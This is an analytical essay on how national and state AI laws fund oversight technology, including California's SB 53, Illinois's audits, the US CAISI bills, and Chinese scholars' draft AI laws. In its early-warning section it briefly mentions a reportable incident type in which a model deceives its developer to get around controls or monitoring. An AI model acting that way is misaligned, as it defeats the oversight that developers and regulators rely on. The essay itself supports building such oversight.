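# Public funding for AI safety, monitoring and assurance technology in national AI laws

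## What these provisions are and what they pay for

AI laws consist mostly of rules for companies. Some national AI laws and drafts, and a few American state laws, also commit governments to fund, or at least encourage, the technology that makes oversight possible: tests for AI models, systems for monitoring models in use, alarm procedures, and software for compliance and audit. These provisions range from a sentence of encouragement to a named agency with a yearly budget. They matter most for advanced AI, or frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time and the agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built on them.

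### Duties, powers and support

An AI law can impose duties on firms, give powers to authorities, and commit the state to support something. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, does all three. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using over 10^26 computing operations. Their main duty is to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If a developer fails to do so, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The state's support is in a separate section, which provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research and innovation.

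A duty binds a firm from the day it takes effect, regardless of what the state spends. Support has no effect until someone provides money and someone else has the job of spending it, so its effect depends heavily on the wording. A support clause commits the state to encourage or fund an activity without ordering anyone to carry it out. An operative clause names who must do what, and usually by when and with what money. The CalCompute section is operative in almost every respect, but it does not provide the money. It provides for 14 members, names the officials who appoint them, sets a deadline of 1 January 2027 for a report to the Legislature, and lists what the report must contain, including the cost of building the cluster.

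### Four kinds of tool

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. To find out whether a model can attack computer networks, for instance, testers might give it a replica of a company's network and record how far it gets without help. Developers run such tests before release to decide what safeguards a model needs, and outside evaluators repeat or extend them. Good tests also require resources and access to the model. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, lists what evaluators should get under the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. The list includes computing power, engineers, at least twenty business days with the model before release and, where security allows, a version of the model with most of its guardrails off.

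Governments do some of this testing through AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Both originally had "safety" in their names. The change follows a wider move away from the word, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier-AI rules, also traces through the international AI summits. These institutes are not regulators. CAISI tests models before release by agreement with their developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in 2026, joining Anthropic and OpenAI.

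Monitoring is the continuing observation of AI systems and their effects once they are in use. Developers monitor their own products, typically through logs and automatic filters that flag suspicious requests. No single developer can see the whole market, but a public body can help provide that view. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would have NIST set up a voluntary programme to track AI vulnerabilities and flaws. A safety institute or regulator could use such a register to see that a fault in one product also affects others built on the same model.

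Early warning means a procedure that turns monitoring signals into an alert in time for someone to act. California's version is a reporting channel at the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident there within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, according to METR. Most of California's channel is closer to accident reporting than to early warning, because three of the four types of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened. Only the remaining type can be reported before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

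Compliance and audit tools are for people who have to show or check that a developer did what it was supposed to do. This work is generally called assurance, which means checking and communicating, with evidence, whether an AI system meets stated requirements. Compliance technology is software that helps a firm meet a legal duty or helps a regulator check that it has. Illinois will create steady demand for both. From 2028, every large frontier developer there must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it wrote, published and followed its framework. The auditor will need to trace each promise in the framework to a record of what the company did, which will be slow if every company keeps its records differently. Another of the House bills would have NIST run a pilot to develop voluntary resources for documenting AI models. Developers would fill in these documents, auditors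 would test them against the underlying records, and regulators would mostly read the results.

Outside researchers who want to test large models especially need computing power, and support provisions often pay for computers before they pay for any particular test. In a report of 16 November 2026, a California state agency said it wants CalCompute, a public computing cluster, to give independent researchers the capacity to test advanced systems and evaluate safety measures, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). But SB 53 does not limit the cluster to that use, so funding it does not guarantee funding for oversight. The director of the group now planning the cluster called safety oversight "such a small aspect" of the larger need.

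### A limit needs a measurement

An authority can enforce a limit only if it can measure compliance. A speed limit requires a speedometer for the driver and a radar gun for the police. Frontier-AI laws likewise require measuring tools for developers and for whoever checks them.

California's SB 53, for example, requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for identifying models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including one in which the model gives expert-level assistance in creating a biological weapon. To apply such a threshold, someone has to express "expert-level" as a test score. That requires tasks that resemble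 weapons work closely enough to be informative but are still safe to use, and a record of how well specialists and beginners do on them without the model. It also requires a method for drawing out the model's best performance, because a model that does badly when tested carelessly may do well for a determined user. A developer needs all three before it can choose the score at which extra safeguards begin.

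The statute leaves all of this to the developer. An Attorney General who suspects that a company has misjudged its model can read the company's published summary and go to court, but has no independent measurement of the model unless someone outside the company can run the tests. Checking whether a document exists and whether the company followed it is far easier. The Illinois audits also check procedure and, on METR's reading of the law, do not assess whether the models are safe.

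Legislatures have reason to require developers to publish, report or follow a procedure, because these duties need little new science and courts can apply them now. But a developer can comply in full and still release a dangerous model, because nobody with authority has measured the danger. A legislature that wants to regulate the danger itself needs a way to get it measured.

Even the simpler threshold in SB 53 needs some checking. Anyone with good records of the hardware and running time can estimate whether a training run passed 10^26 operations. But the size of a run is only a rough guide to what the model can do, and the Legislature evidently expected the threshold to become outdated. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must assess the law's definitions every year and recommend any changes. Among other things, it must consider whether people other than the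 developer can verify which firms and models the law covers.

### From draft to law

Support provisions appear in texts of very different standing. Scholars' drafts are at one end. These are proposals that academics write in the form of a statute. They have no legal force and may have no government sponsor, though officials can borrow from them later. Legal scholars in China have published draft AI laws of this kind that include support provisions.

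On 4 June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes it as a 269-page text for industry, researchers and the public to respond to. Legislators use discussion drafts to get comments before they commit themselves. The draft is not yet a bill, so neither chamber can vote on it.

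Within seven weeks, part of the discussion draft had become a bill that a committee could take up. On 23 July, Obernolte and colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), it is a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger text. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarizes its duties as independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments. The discussion draft also included a statutory basis for CAISI, but a separate bill to provide one was already moving through the House Science Committee. Congress could therefore enact either the duties or the support for CAISI without the other.

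In Congress, a bill normally goes from committee to a vote of the full chamber, then through the other chamber, and then to the president for signature. Many stall. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. Bills also change as they move. *SB 53* (CalMatters, 2025) shows that the California bill at one point required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Lawmakers removed that requirement before the final vote, and developers now only have to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. Citations of a provision should therefore specify the version of the bill.

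The parts of an enacted law may start on different dates. Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later. A support provision may have a funding condition instead of a start date.

### From law to money

In the United States, one law usually creates a programme and another pays for it. The first, an authorisation, sets up or continues the programme and permits spending on it, often up to a stated sum. The second, an appropriation, provides the money. *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* (Heniff, 2006) describes these as sequential steps and says that the first is based on House and Senate rules. The second is required by the Constitution, which forbids any withdrawal from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law (Congressional Research Service, *The Appropriations Process*, 2022).

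An authorisation provides no money without an appropriation, but Congress can and does appropriate money for programmes that lack a current authorisation. House members may object to such spending on procedural grounds, but the House usually waives the objection for the final compromise text, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process*, a page that reproduces a 1998 Congressional Budget Office explanation. According to the same page, an authorisation can specify a fixed sum or "such sums as are necessary", and it can run for one year, for several, or permanently. Some authorising laws create the spending themselves, without a separate appropriation, which is how most of the large benefit programmes work.

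The amounts Congress authorises and appropriates can differ widely, as they do for CAISI. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, though no statute had established it. The bill that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in all. Its sponsor, Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to authorise $100 million a year. He then withdrew the amendment and conceded, Roll Call reported, that nobody could yet say how much CAISI needs. Enacting the bill at either figure would authorise a larger budget for CAISI but would not provide any additional money.

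The additional money would have to come from the yearly spending bill for the Commerce Department, which had not been enacted when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, reports that on 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill making *appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026) was still a committee draft, and the government was running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December.

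The CalCompute section of California's SB 53 takes effect "only upon an appropriation". The law's duties on developers carry no such condition and have applied since 1 January 2026. In May 2026 the state left CalCompute out of its budget, so the consortium of 14 appointed members described in the statute had no legal basis. An independent group that had been working with the responsible agency then organised its own consortium with the agency's approval. According to StateScoop, its report is expected by 1 January. These volunteers, whom the statute does not mention, may still do the planning, but the computing cluster itself has no funding. In its November report, the agency proposes raising money for it through a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations.

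## Deciding what public money is needed for

Some oversight tools will get built without public money. A developer has good reason to log what its own product does, because customers leave when it fails, so a grant for that work would mostly save the developer money. A tool belongs in a support clause only if there is a reason why firms, buyers or donors will not supply it, or why the state cannot rely on what they supply. There are five such reasons, and a drafter can test a tool against each. If one applies, the state has a reason to act, though a levy or a fine may work better than a grant.

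### Each firm waits for another

A good test of whether an AI model can help build a biological weapon would be useful to every developer, whoever paid for it, so each has a reason to let another pay. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) sets out this problem in a small economic model of benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers score their AI models. In it, a benchmark's value to society depends on its validity, meaning how closely its scores track what AI models can really do. A private producer collects only a fraction α of that value, so it stops spending on validity once its share of the added value no longer covers the added cost, even though society would gain from further spending. This conclusion follows directly from the assumption that α is below 1, so a drafter still has to judge how far below 1 it is for the tool in question.

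Their account of how benchmarks age matters more for the budget. A task separates strong models from weak ones only if its difficulty is close to what the best models can do, and it loses value if it leaks into training data. As models improve, easy tasks no longer separate them, and writing harder ones requires experts who are scarcer and more expensive. SuperGLUE, a well-known language benchmark, lasted eighteen months before models beat the human score. A single grant for a test of advanced AI therefore funds a test that will be useful only for a short time.

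Shared evaluations, registers of incidents and common formats for documentation all pass this test. A tool fails it if one firm gains enough to pay the whole cost, or if the supplier can charge every user, as with ordinary business software. Firms can also organise themselves if they are few and frightened enough. It took the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 to get American nuclear operators to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, does research and grades operators. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, counts it as an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but adds that it was backed by the federal regulator's power to revoke licences.

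### Outsiders bear the harm

A firm will spend too little on preventing harm that it does not suffer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of intimate images made without consent, where the victims suffer the harm and the developer does not pay for it. A developer that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival. The argument for public funding is strongest for dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring for misuse, and early warning. It is weak for failures that mainly annoy paying customers, because they can compare how often chatbots make things up and switch to a more reliable one. Trout argues that preventing a rare catastrophe brings a firm no comparable advantage.

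Harm to outsiders justifies intervention, but not necessarily public spending, because a fine or damages award can make the firm pay for the harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. It finds that audits and fines raise safety spending without public funds, though they lower profits and may slow adoption. The model assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. Harm to outsiders therefore doesn't justify public spending when a court can trace the harm to a firm that is able to pay for it. It does when the harm is hard to trace, could exceed everything the firm owns, or can't yet be measured well enough to set a penalty.

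### Buyers cannot judge quality

A company that needs an audit tool may be unable to tell a careful product from a sloppy one. If so, buyers will not pay extra for the careful product, and its maker has little reason to maintain its quality. This problem mainly affects compliance tools, audit tools and commercial evaluations. Even specialists find it hard to assess the quality of benchmarks, because many rely on undisclosed data or unvalidated metrics, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

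The state can fix this by paying for a set of reference cases with known answers, running the competing tools on them and publishing the results. It does not have to buy or build the tools itself.

The state is also not always the right party to do the checking. Insurers such as Munich Re and Chubb now cover some AI failures, which gives them a reason to find out which products are sound. Trout argues that it is hard to claim a serious market failure when this market has both buyers and sellers. Trout, who works for one of the sellers, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, concedes that the policies cover only small and medium accidents. Better information also does not help if the buyer wants a lenient audit. A developer that hires its own auditor, as developers in Illinois will, may already know which auditors are strict.

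### The state needs its own check

Sometimes the state cannot rely on a good tool because the firm under scrutiny runs it. Developers disclose only part of what they know about what went into training, what problems came up and how the model did on internal tests. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades the main developers, reports that company safety frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends a "trust but verify" approach in which companies publish information to a clear standard and somebody else verifies their safety claims.

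This is the best argument for public evaluations and for audit tools that a regulator can run itself. It also supports monitoring across companies and early warning of incidents that a firm would prefer to keep quiet. It is a weaker argument for taxpayers' money than it looks, because independence depends on who controls the work. The state can charge developers a fee and give the proceeds to a body that chooses its own tests and staff. The argument doesn't apply to facts that anyone can easily confirm from existing records. A drafter should also withhold the money if the checker will have no access to the model, since it would have nothing to check.

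### The tool must come first

The Illinois audits due from 2028 will be shallow if the tools for checking companies' promises against their records are not ready by then. A duty to report incidents likewise requires a working channel on the day it begins. Bommasani and colleagues argue from the history of the internet that early design choices tend to persist, and this seems especially likely for audit records. Agreeing on a format is much easier before each company has built its own system.

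Compliance technology and reporting channels benefit most from early money. Evaluation tasks written three years before a legal limit takes effect may be useless by the time anyone applies them, so early money for evaluations is safer spent on staff and secure facilities than on a finished set of questions.

A duty fails this test if it needs no new tool, as with publishing a safety framework. It can also fail if the duty alone is enough to attract suppliers, since some firms will prepare to provide compulsory audits without a grant.

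### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a shared monitoring tool costs $10 million to build. Eight developers would each gain $2 million from fewer failures and less duplicated work. The tool would also cut the chance of a $1 billion accident by three percentage points, sparing the public $30 million in expected harm.

No developer builds the tool alone, because it would spend $10 million to gain $2 million. But the tool would benefit the firms by $16 million in total and the public by $30 million, for a net gain of $36 million after the cost of building it.

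Taxpayers do not have to pay for the tool, however, because the firms' own gains exceed its cost. A levy of $1.25 million on each firm would cover the cost and leave each firm $750,000 better off. With a levy, the drafter would also not have to defend the $30 million, the least certain number in the example, because the tool's benefits would exceed its cost even if it prevented no public harm.

The firms could in principle form a club and share the cost voluntarily, but each does better outside the club, where it gets the full $2 million without paying. If two firms stay out, the other six pay about $1.67 million each and still gain. If a third stays out, the remaining five only break even, and if a fourth does, the remaining members lose money. A compulsory levy removes the option of staying out. Tsoy's model has a similar problem. The businesses that use an AI model would together gain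 from paying its supplier to invest more in safety, but they negotiate their fees separately, so they never make the payment. A government could subsidise the supplier and recover part of the money by taxing the participants.

Now suppose each firm gains only $1 million. Together they gain $8 million, $2 million less than the tool costs, and an equal levy to cover the full cost would leave each firm $250,000 worse off. The tool is still worth building, with a net gain of $28 million, and would be worth building if it prevented more than $2 million in harm. The state could levy $8 million and add $2 million itself. It could also charge the firms the full cost, on the grounds that their products create the risk.

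Charging these eight firms the full cost is reasonable if they are the source of the harm. It works badly if much of the harm comes from freely downloadable models made abroad, if the firms can easily leave the country, or if the levy would raise money only after the tool is needed. In the last case, the state can pay first and recover the cost later.

A subsidy would be a mistake if a single firm stood to gain $12 million from the tool, because that firm would build it anyway. The law would still need to get the firm to share the tool, which calls for a different kind of provision.

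### How much safety work there is now

Firms underinvest in safety when they spend less on it than would be worth spending. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and based its concern on economic theory and evidence from other industries. Researchers have since counted safety papers and the people working on safety. These counts give some idea of the level of effort but cannot show what the right level would be.

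Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Safety papers, defined narrowly as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Such estimates depend mostly on how safety is defined. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, used a broader definition and a somewhat different set of conferences, and puts the share at about 12% in 2025, up from 9% in 2022.

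Of Silva's 2,182 safety papers, 72% were on interpretability (explaining how models work inside), red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 42 papers in six years were mainly on monitoring (18), auditing and third-party evaluation (13) or dangerous-capability evaluations (11). These counts probably understate the work on these tools, since each paper was given one main topic and much practical testing never becomes a conference paper, but 42 is still very few. General funding for "AI safety research" would probably go to the topics where most safety researchers already work, so a support clause should name the tools it is meant to fund.

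Corporate research shows a similar pattern. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which covers generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, finds that companies concentrated their safety work on alignment and testing and gave low priority to risks after deployment. By its figures, about 20% of corporate papers concerned safety and reliability, against 14% of academic ones. These figures don't show what share of their total research companies devote to safety. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, tried to measure that share from the publications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but readers pointed out that these companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so most of their research is missing from the total.

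Staff numbers avoid that problem but have others. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), called investment in safety roles "a rounding error" next to spending on more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives the count as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The summary notes that the count comes with no definition of safety work. The total covers all employees, so the share among researchers must be higher, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

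The available figures suggest that philanthropic grants for AI safety came to roughly half a billion dollars in 2025, with some double counting. About $400 million of that came from one funder, Coefficient Giving. Plans and estimates for 2026 add up to about three times the 2025 total. CAISI's appropriation for fiscal 2026 is far smaller, at most $10 million. Developers spend far more than philanthropic funders. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a single state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. But testing a model may cost much less than building it, so the gap in spending does not prove a shortage of public money.

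The growth of philanthropy weakens the case for broad public research grants, but it does much less to reduce the state's need to run its own checks. One of the large new funders, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a big stake in OpenAI, and donors have no obligation to keep funding a test that a regulator has come to depend on.

Modest sums may still achieve a lot. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of priorities in AI reliability and security research, classed an area as tractable if respondents thought $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvement. It recommends direct government funding for the most promising areas, and larger, longer commitments for important but less tractable ones, such as supply chain security. These are experts' guesses about their own field, so I would treat them as a guide to where to look.

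### Objections to paying

Public money may simply replace private money, and in Tsoy's model the replacement can be complete. Each business that uses the AI model wants a certain total amount of safety work, k, and does whatever part of it the supplier has not already done. Its own effort is therefore max(0, k − s), where s is the useful part of the supplier's work. As long as the business is still doing some work itself, each extra unit of useful work from the supplier reduces the business's effort by one unit, and the total stays at k. The total rises only when the supplier's useful work exceeds k.

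The supplier in Tsoy's model is a company, but a public agency could have the same effect if it did work that firms already do. In the model, a subsidy that makes safety work cheaper for firms instead raises the amount they want. A drafter can therefore limit displacement by funding work that firms would not do at all, or by sharing the cost of additional work. Public testing also risks displacement, because a developer might cut back its own tests once an institute repeats them. The law should therefore keep the developer's duty to test.

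A second complaint is that public funding is unfair because the firms that create the risk should pay to control it. This is correct in cases like the first version of the worked example, where a levy is better than a subsidy. California's proposed surcharge on verification fees follows the same principle. Trout would go further and make developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that they own together. The mutual would in effect be a joint venture in safety research, and because all the main developers would belong to it, few of the benefits would go to firms that had not paid. But Trout still considers public grants essential, and does not expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' current products. Public money is also useful for starting work before a levy comes in, and for addressing risks whose creators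 the state cannot charge.

Safety research can also make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, is both a safety technique and central to how companies build commercial models. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Within the rules Gan tested, committing computing power to safety before the safety technology is known has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability.

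The objection is strongest against open-ended grants for training methods and weak against an incident register, a reporting channel or audit software. Evaluations fall in between, because developers can train their models on published tasks. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the live tasks secret while publishing the procedures for writing and scoring them, which would reduce this problem and keep the tests useful for longer.

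Finally, a government can fund tools as a way of putting off rules, since it can usually argue that more study is needed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may produce bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed. Funding does not have to cause delay. In California, the duties on developers took effect while the public computing cluster went unfunded. But a clause that funds research without setting dates gives a reluctant government an excuse to wait. A drafter can bring the duties that need no new tool into force immediately, and set a deadline for the funded body to report whether its measurements are good enough to support the rest. The legislature would then have to decide on the basis of that report, even if the funded body found that the tools were not ready.

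## Support clauses in China's draft AI laws

Chinese legal scholars have written support clauses for nearly every kind of oversight tool, but hardly any specify a funding amount or a date. The two main texts are the Model Law of 2023 and the Scholars' Draft of 2024. China still has no general AI law, and its binding rules contain only small parts of what the scholars proposed.

### Article 58 of the Model Law

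A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led by the legal scholar Zhou Hui released version 1.0 of the Model Law in August 2023. The law's main support clause for oversight is a single sentence, Article 58 ("Technical Governance"). In DigiChina's English text, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), the state "supports" companies, research institutions and other organisations in developing technology for monitoring and warning, safety or security assessment, and emergency response. It also "encourages" the use of regulatory technology (software that helps an authority supervise) and compliance technology.

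Article 58 lists a good range of tools, including those for containing an incident after it is detected, which lawmakers easily forget. Almost any organisation could qualify for support. But "supports" could mean a grant, free computing time, a tax break or just a public endorsement, and "encourages" commits the state to even less. The article specifies no amount of money, responsible body, deadline or reporting duty, so nobody could later show that the state had failed to comply.

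The Model Law is specific about permits and penalties. Some AI products would need a permit, and the authority would have 10 working days for a first check of each application and normally 45 days to decide. Serious violations could cost a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of the previous year's revenue. The Model Law also proposes a National AI Office to run the system, but the subject of Article 58 is "the State". Under Article 70, superiors can order a state body that fails to perform its duties to correct this, and can punish the officials responsible, but no particular official is responsible for Article 58.

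Article 51 is much closer to an operative clause. It gives the national AI authority the job of organising the monitoring, evaluation and audit of AI technology. The authority must also set up a warning mechanism, collect and analyse information about risks, and prepare for emergencies. Article 57 adds that it should build up specialist teams and technical skills. These articles assign tasks to a named body, but still set no budget or date. Articles 51 and 58 would work well together if the authority had to fund, test or buy the tools that outside organisations develop, but the draft does not require this.

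The funding provisions are in a separate chapter about promoting AI. Article 21 encourages local governments and departments to support "core areas and key links" of AI through investment guidance funds, state-backed funds meant to draw in private capital. A monitoring tool might count as a key link, but a fund seeking a return will prefer a product with paying customers, which a shared register of incidents does not have. Article 22 encourages public bodies to try out AI and to give priority to "safe/secure and reliable" products. This would pay for AI systems instead of oversight tools, although it could create some demand for assurance if suppliers had to prove their products were safe. The article does not specify what would count as proof.

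The Model Law's duties would probably promote compliance technology more than Article 58 would. Companies that provide AI services would have to keep automatic logs and carry out an audit at least every two years. A company that broke the law could avoid an administrative penalty if its compliance programme passed an evaluation. These rules would give companies a reason to buy good compliance software even without state funding.

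### Funding in the Scholars' Draft

Six academics and an engineer from a government-affiliated think tank wrote the second text, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). It has support clauses in more articles than the Model Law does, and a few of those articles provide for funding.

| Article | Who acts | What it provides | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
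| 18 | The state | Promotes innovation in key AI technologies | Funding and experimental facilities for research that the government already finances |
| 25 | The state | Supports cybersecurity, data security and algorithm security technology, and related services | None mentioned |
| 29 | The state | Supports basic and applied basic research, new companies and key projects | Special funding, tax credits, and priority in procurement for safe and reliable AI |
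| 63 | Oversight departments | A monitoring, warning and notification system, and an emergency plan with regular drills | None mentioned |
| 64 | The state | Promotes an assessment industry and sets up a testing platform | None mentioned |
| 67 | Departments, trade bodies, companies and research institutions | Encourages them to develop and share security technology and information | None mentioned |

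The contrast between Articles 25 and 29 matters most for oversight. Article 25 gives basic AI research "special funding support", whether or not it concerns safety, while Article 29 gives security technology only "support". A laboratory working on a new way to train models could therefore cite a promise of money, but a company building a monitoring system could not. Some safety work, such as the study of how models work inside, would also qualify as basic research, but an incident register or a reporting channel would not. Article 18 could fill the gap if the government classed oversight tools as key technologies, but the draft leaves that decision open. The promise of funding is also partly circular, because it offers money to research that already has government funding.

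Article 63 of the Scholars' Draft would make officials responsible for monitoring and warning, much as Article 51 of the Model Law would. But the Scholars' Draft has no single AI office. Its "main oversight departments" are the ministries and local agencies that already supervise each industry. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, describes the Model Law as centralised and precautionary, and the Scholars' Draft as more flexible and more favourable to innovation. The flexible arrangement makes early warning harder, because a fault in one general-purpose model could appear in hospitals, banks and schools in the same week, and each would report it to a different department. The draft includes a national coordination mechanism, but its listed tasks do not expressly include combining these reports.

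A central AI office would not automatically end fragmented supervision. *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, Webster and Zhou's forum on the Model Law, includes a comment by Mingli Shi on what Chinese speakers call "nine dragons governing water", where several agencies claim authority over the same subject. Shi pointed out that supervision stayed fragmented even after China's privacy law gave one agency a coordinating role. A new AI office would need its own powers of investigation and enforcement, and existing agencies would have to give up some of theirs.

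### A national testing platform

Article 64 of the Scholars' Draft contains the most concrete project in either text. The state would coordinate the building of an AI assessment platform, with a framework for what to test, a dataset of test questions and standards for what counts as a good result. The platform's technical interface would be open to companies. A company could presumably connect its model, have it tested, and get a score that others could compare with its competitors' scores. The state would also promote mutual recognition of results, so that a company would not have to repeat the same assessment for every department or customer.

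A platform like this addresses two of the reasons for public spending. It supplies a shared test that no single company would want to pay for, and it helps buyers who cannot judge quality themselves. The drafters also wanted the platform to be "dynamically updated", which is sensible because benchmarks become less useful as models improve. But Article 64 does not provide the experts or money that updating requires every year.

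The open interface would also let companies record the questions and train their next models on them. To prevent this, the platform would need a steady supply of secret questions, or would have to test a copy of the model that the company does not control.

Companies would not have to use the platform. Article 54 would require developers and providers of "critical AI", a category that includes large foundation models, to assess security risks at least once a year, but they could do this themselves or hire someone else. The platform would be more useful to the authorities, because Article 62 would require them to carry out random inspections and tests of critical AI, and they would need tools for the tests.

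A similar idea later appeared in a Chinese diplomatic proposal, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in July 2025. According to AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap*, the plan calls for shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests and more investment in research on interpretability, transparency and safety.

### Later versions and a tax credit for safety

The Model Law group issued a minor update in September 2023 and *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) the following April. Version 2.0 very likely introduced a tax credit for safety spending. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, lists "tax credits for 'safety governance' research or equipment" among the key provisions of the expert drafts. Version 1.0 of the Model Law contains no such credit, and Article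 29 of the Scholars' Draft gives credits only to companies that run key projects.

This would be much better than Article 58, because a company could calculate how much it would gain once the government set a rate. But it would help only some of the people who build oversight tools. A profitable developer could deduct part of the cost of its testing equipment, but a university laboratory or safety institute would gain little or nothing because it pays little or no profit tax.

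Version 2.0 would also require developers of foundation models to ensure investment in resources for managing safety risks, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The matching article in version 1.0 required a risk management system but did not mention resources. Version 2.0 offered much more support to open-source AI, including its own tax incentives, a dedicated foundation and encouragement for state-owned companies to buy it.

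The summary of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, released by Zhou, Cao and colleagues in June 2025, presents tax incentives and third-party evaluation as help for small and medium-sized enterprises. It does not link the tax incentives to safety spending. Such help can make compliance affordable for small companies, but they rarely develop the most capable models. Version 3.0 also adds protection for whistleblowers, who can provide early warning at almost no public cost.

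### One word for safety and security

These clauses use the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*), which means both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually concerns broad harm from accidents and misuse, and AI security concerns attacks on the AI systems themselves. Translators have to guess whether the Chinese drafters meant one or both. The Model Law's translators chose "security" where the subject seemed to be cybersecurity, data or social stability, and "safety" where it seemed closer to what scientists abroad call AI safety. Where both seemed intended, they wrote "safety/security".

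The same Chinese term can therefore be translated into English in two ways. The Model Law uses 安全评估 both in Article 26, which requires "AI security assessment reports" from companies that want a permit, and in Article 39, which requires "safety/security evaluations" from everyone. The term appears again among the technologies that the state supports under Article 58. Public money for 安全评估 could pay for tests of whether a model helps people make pathogens, whether hackers can steal the training data, or whether a chatbot criticises the government.

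The last possibility is real, because both drafts cover political content. Article 14 of the Model Law requires AI activities to follow "socialist core values". It forbids content that incites subversion or damages the national image, in the same list as terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. Article 47 of the Scholars' Draft requires providers to prevent "false and harmful information" and other illegal content, remove what they find, and report it to the authorities.

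A second, smaller problem is the translation of 应当, the verb Chinese drafters use for legal obligations. The Model Law's translators usually wrote "should" and the Scholars' Draft's translator wrote "shall", so someone comparing the two in English could easily think the Model Law's obligations are weaker than they are.

### What became binding

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. Under a new Article 20 on AI, the state supports basic AI research and key technologies such as algorithms, and promotes the building of computing power and training data resources, according to China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025). The amendment also calls for better ethics rules and stronger risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight, and it encourages the use of AI in managing cybersecurity.

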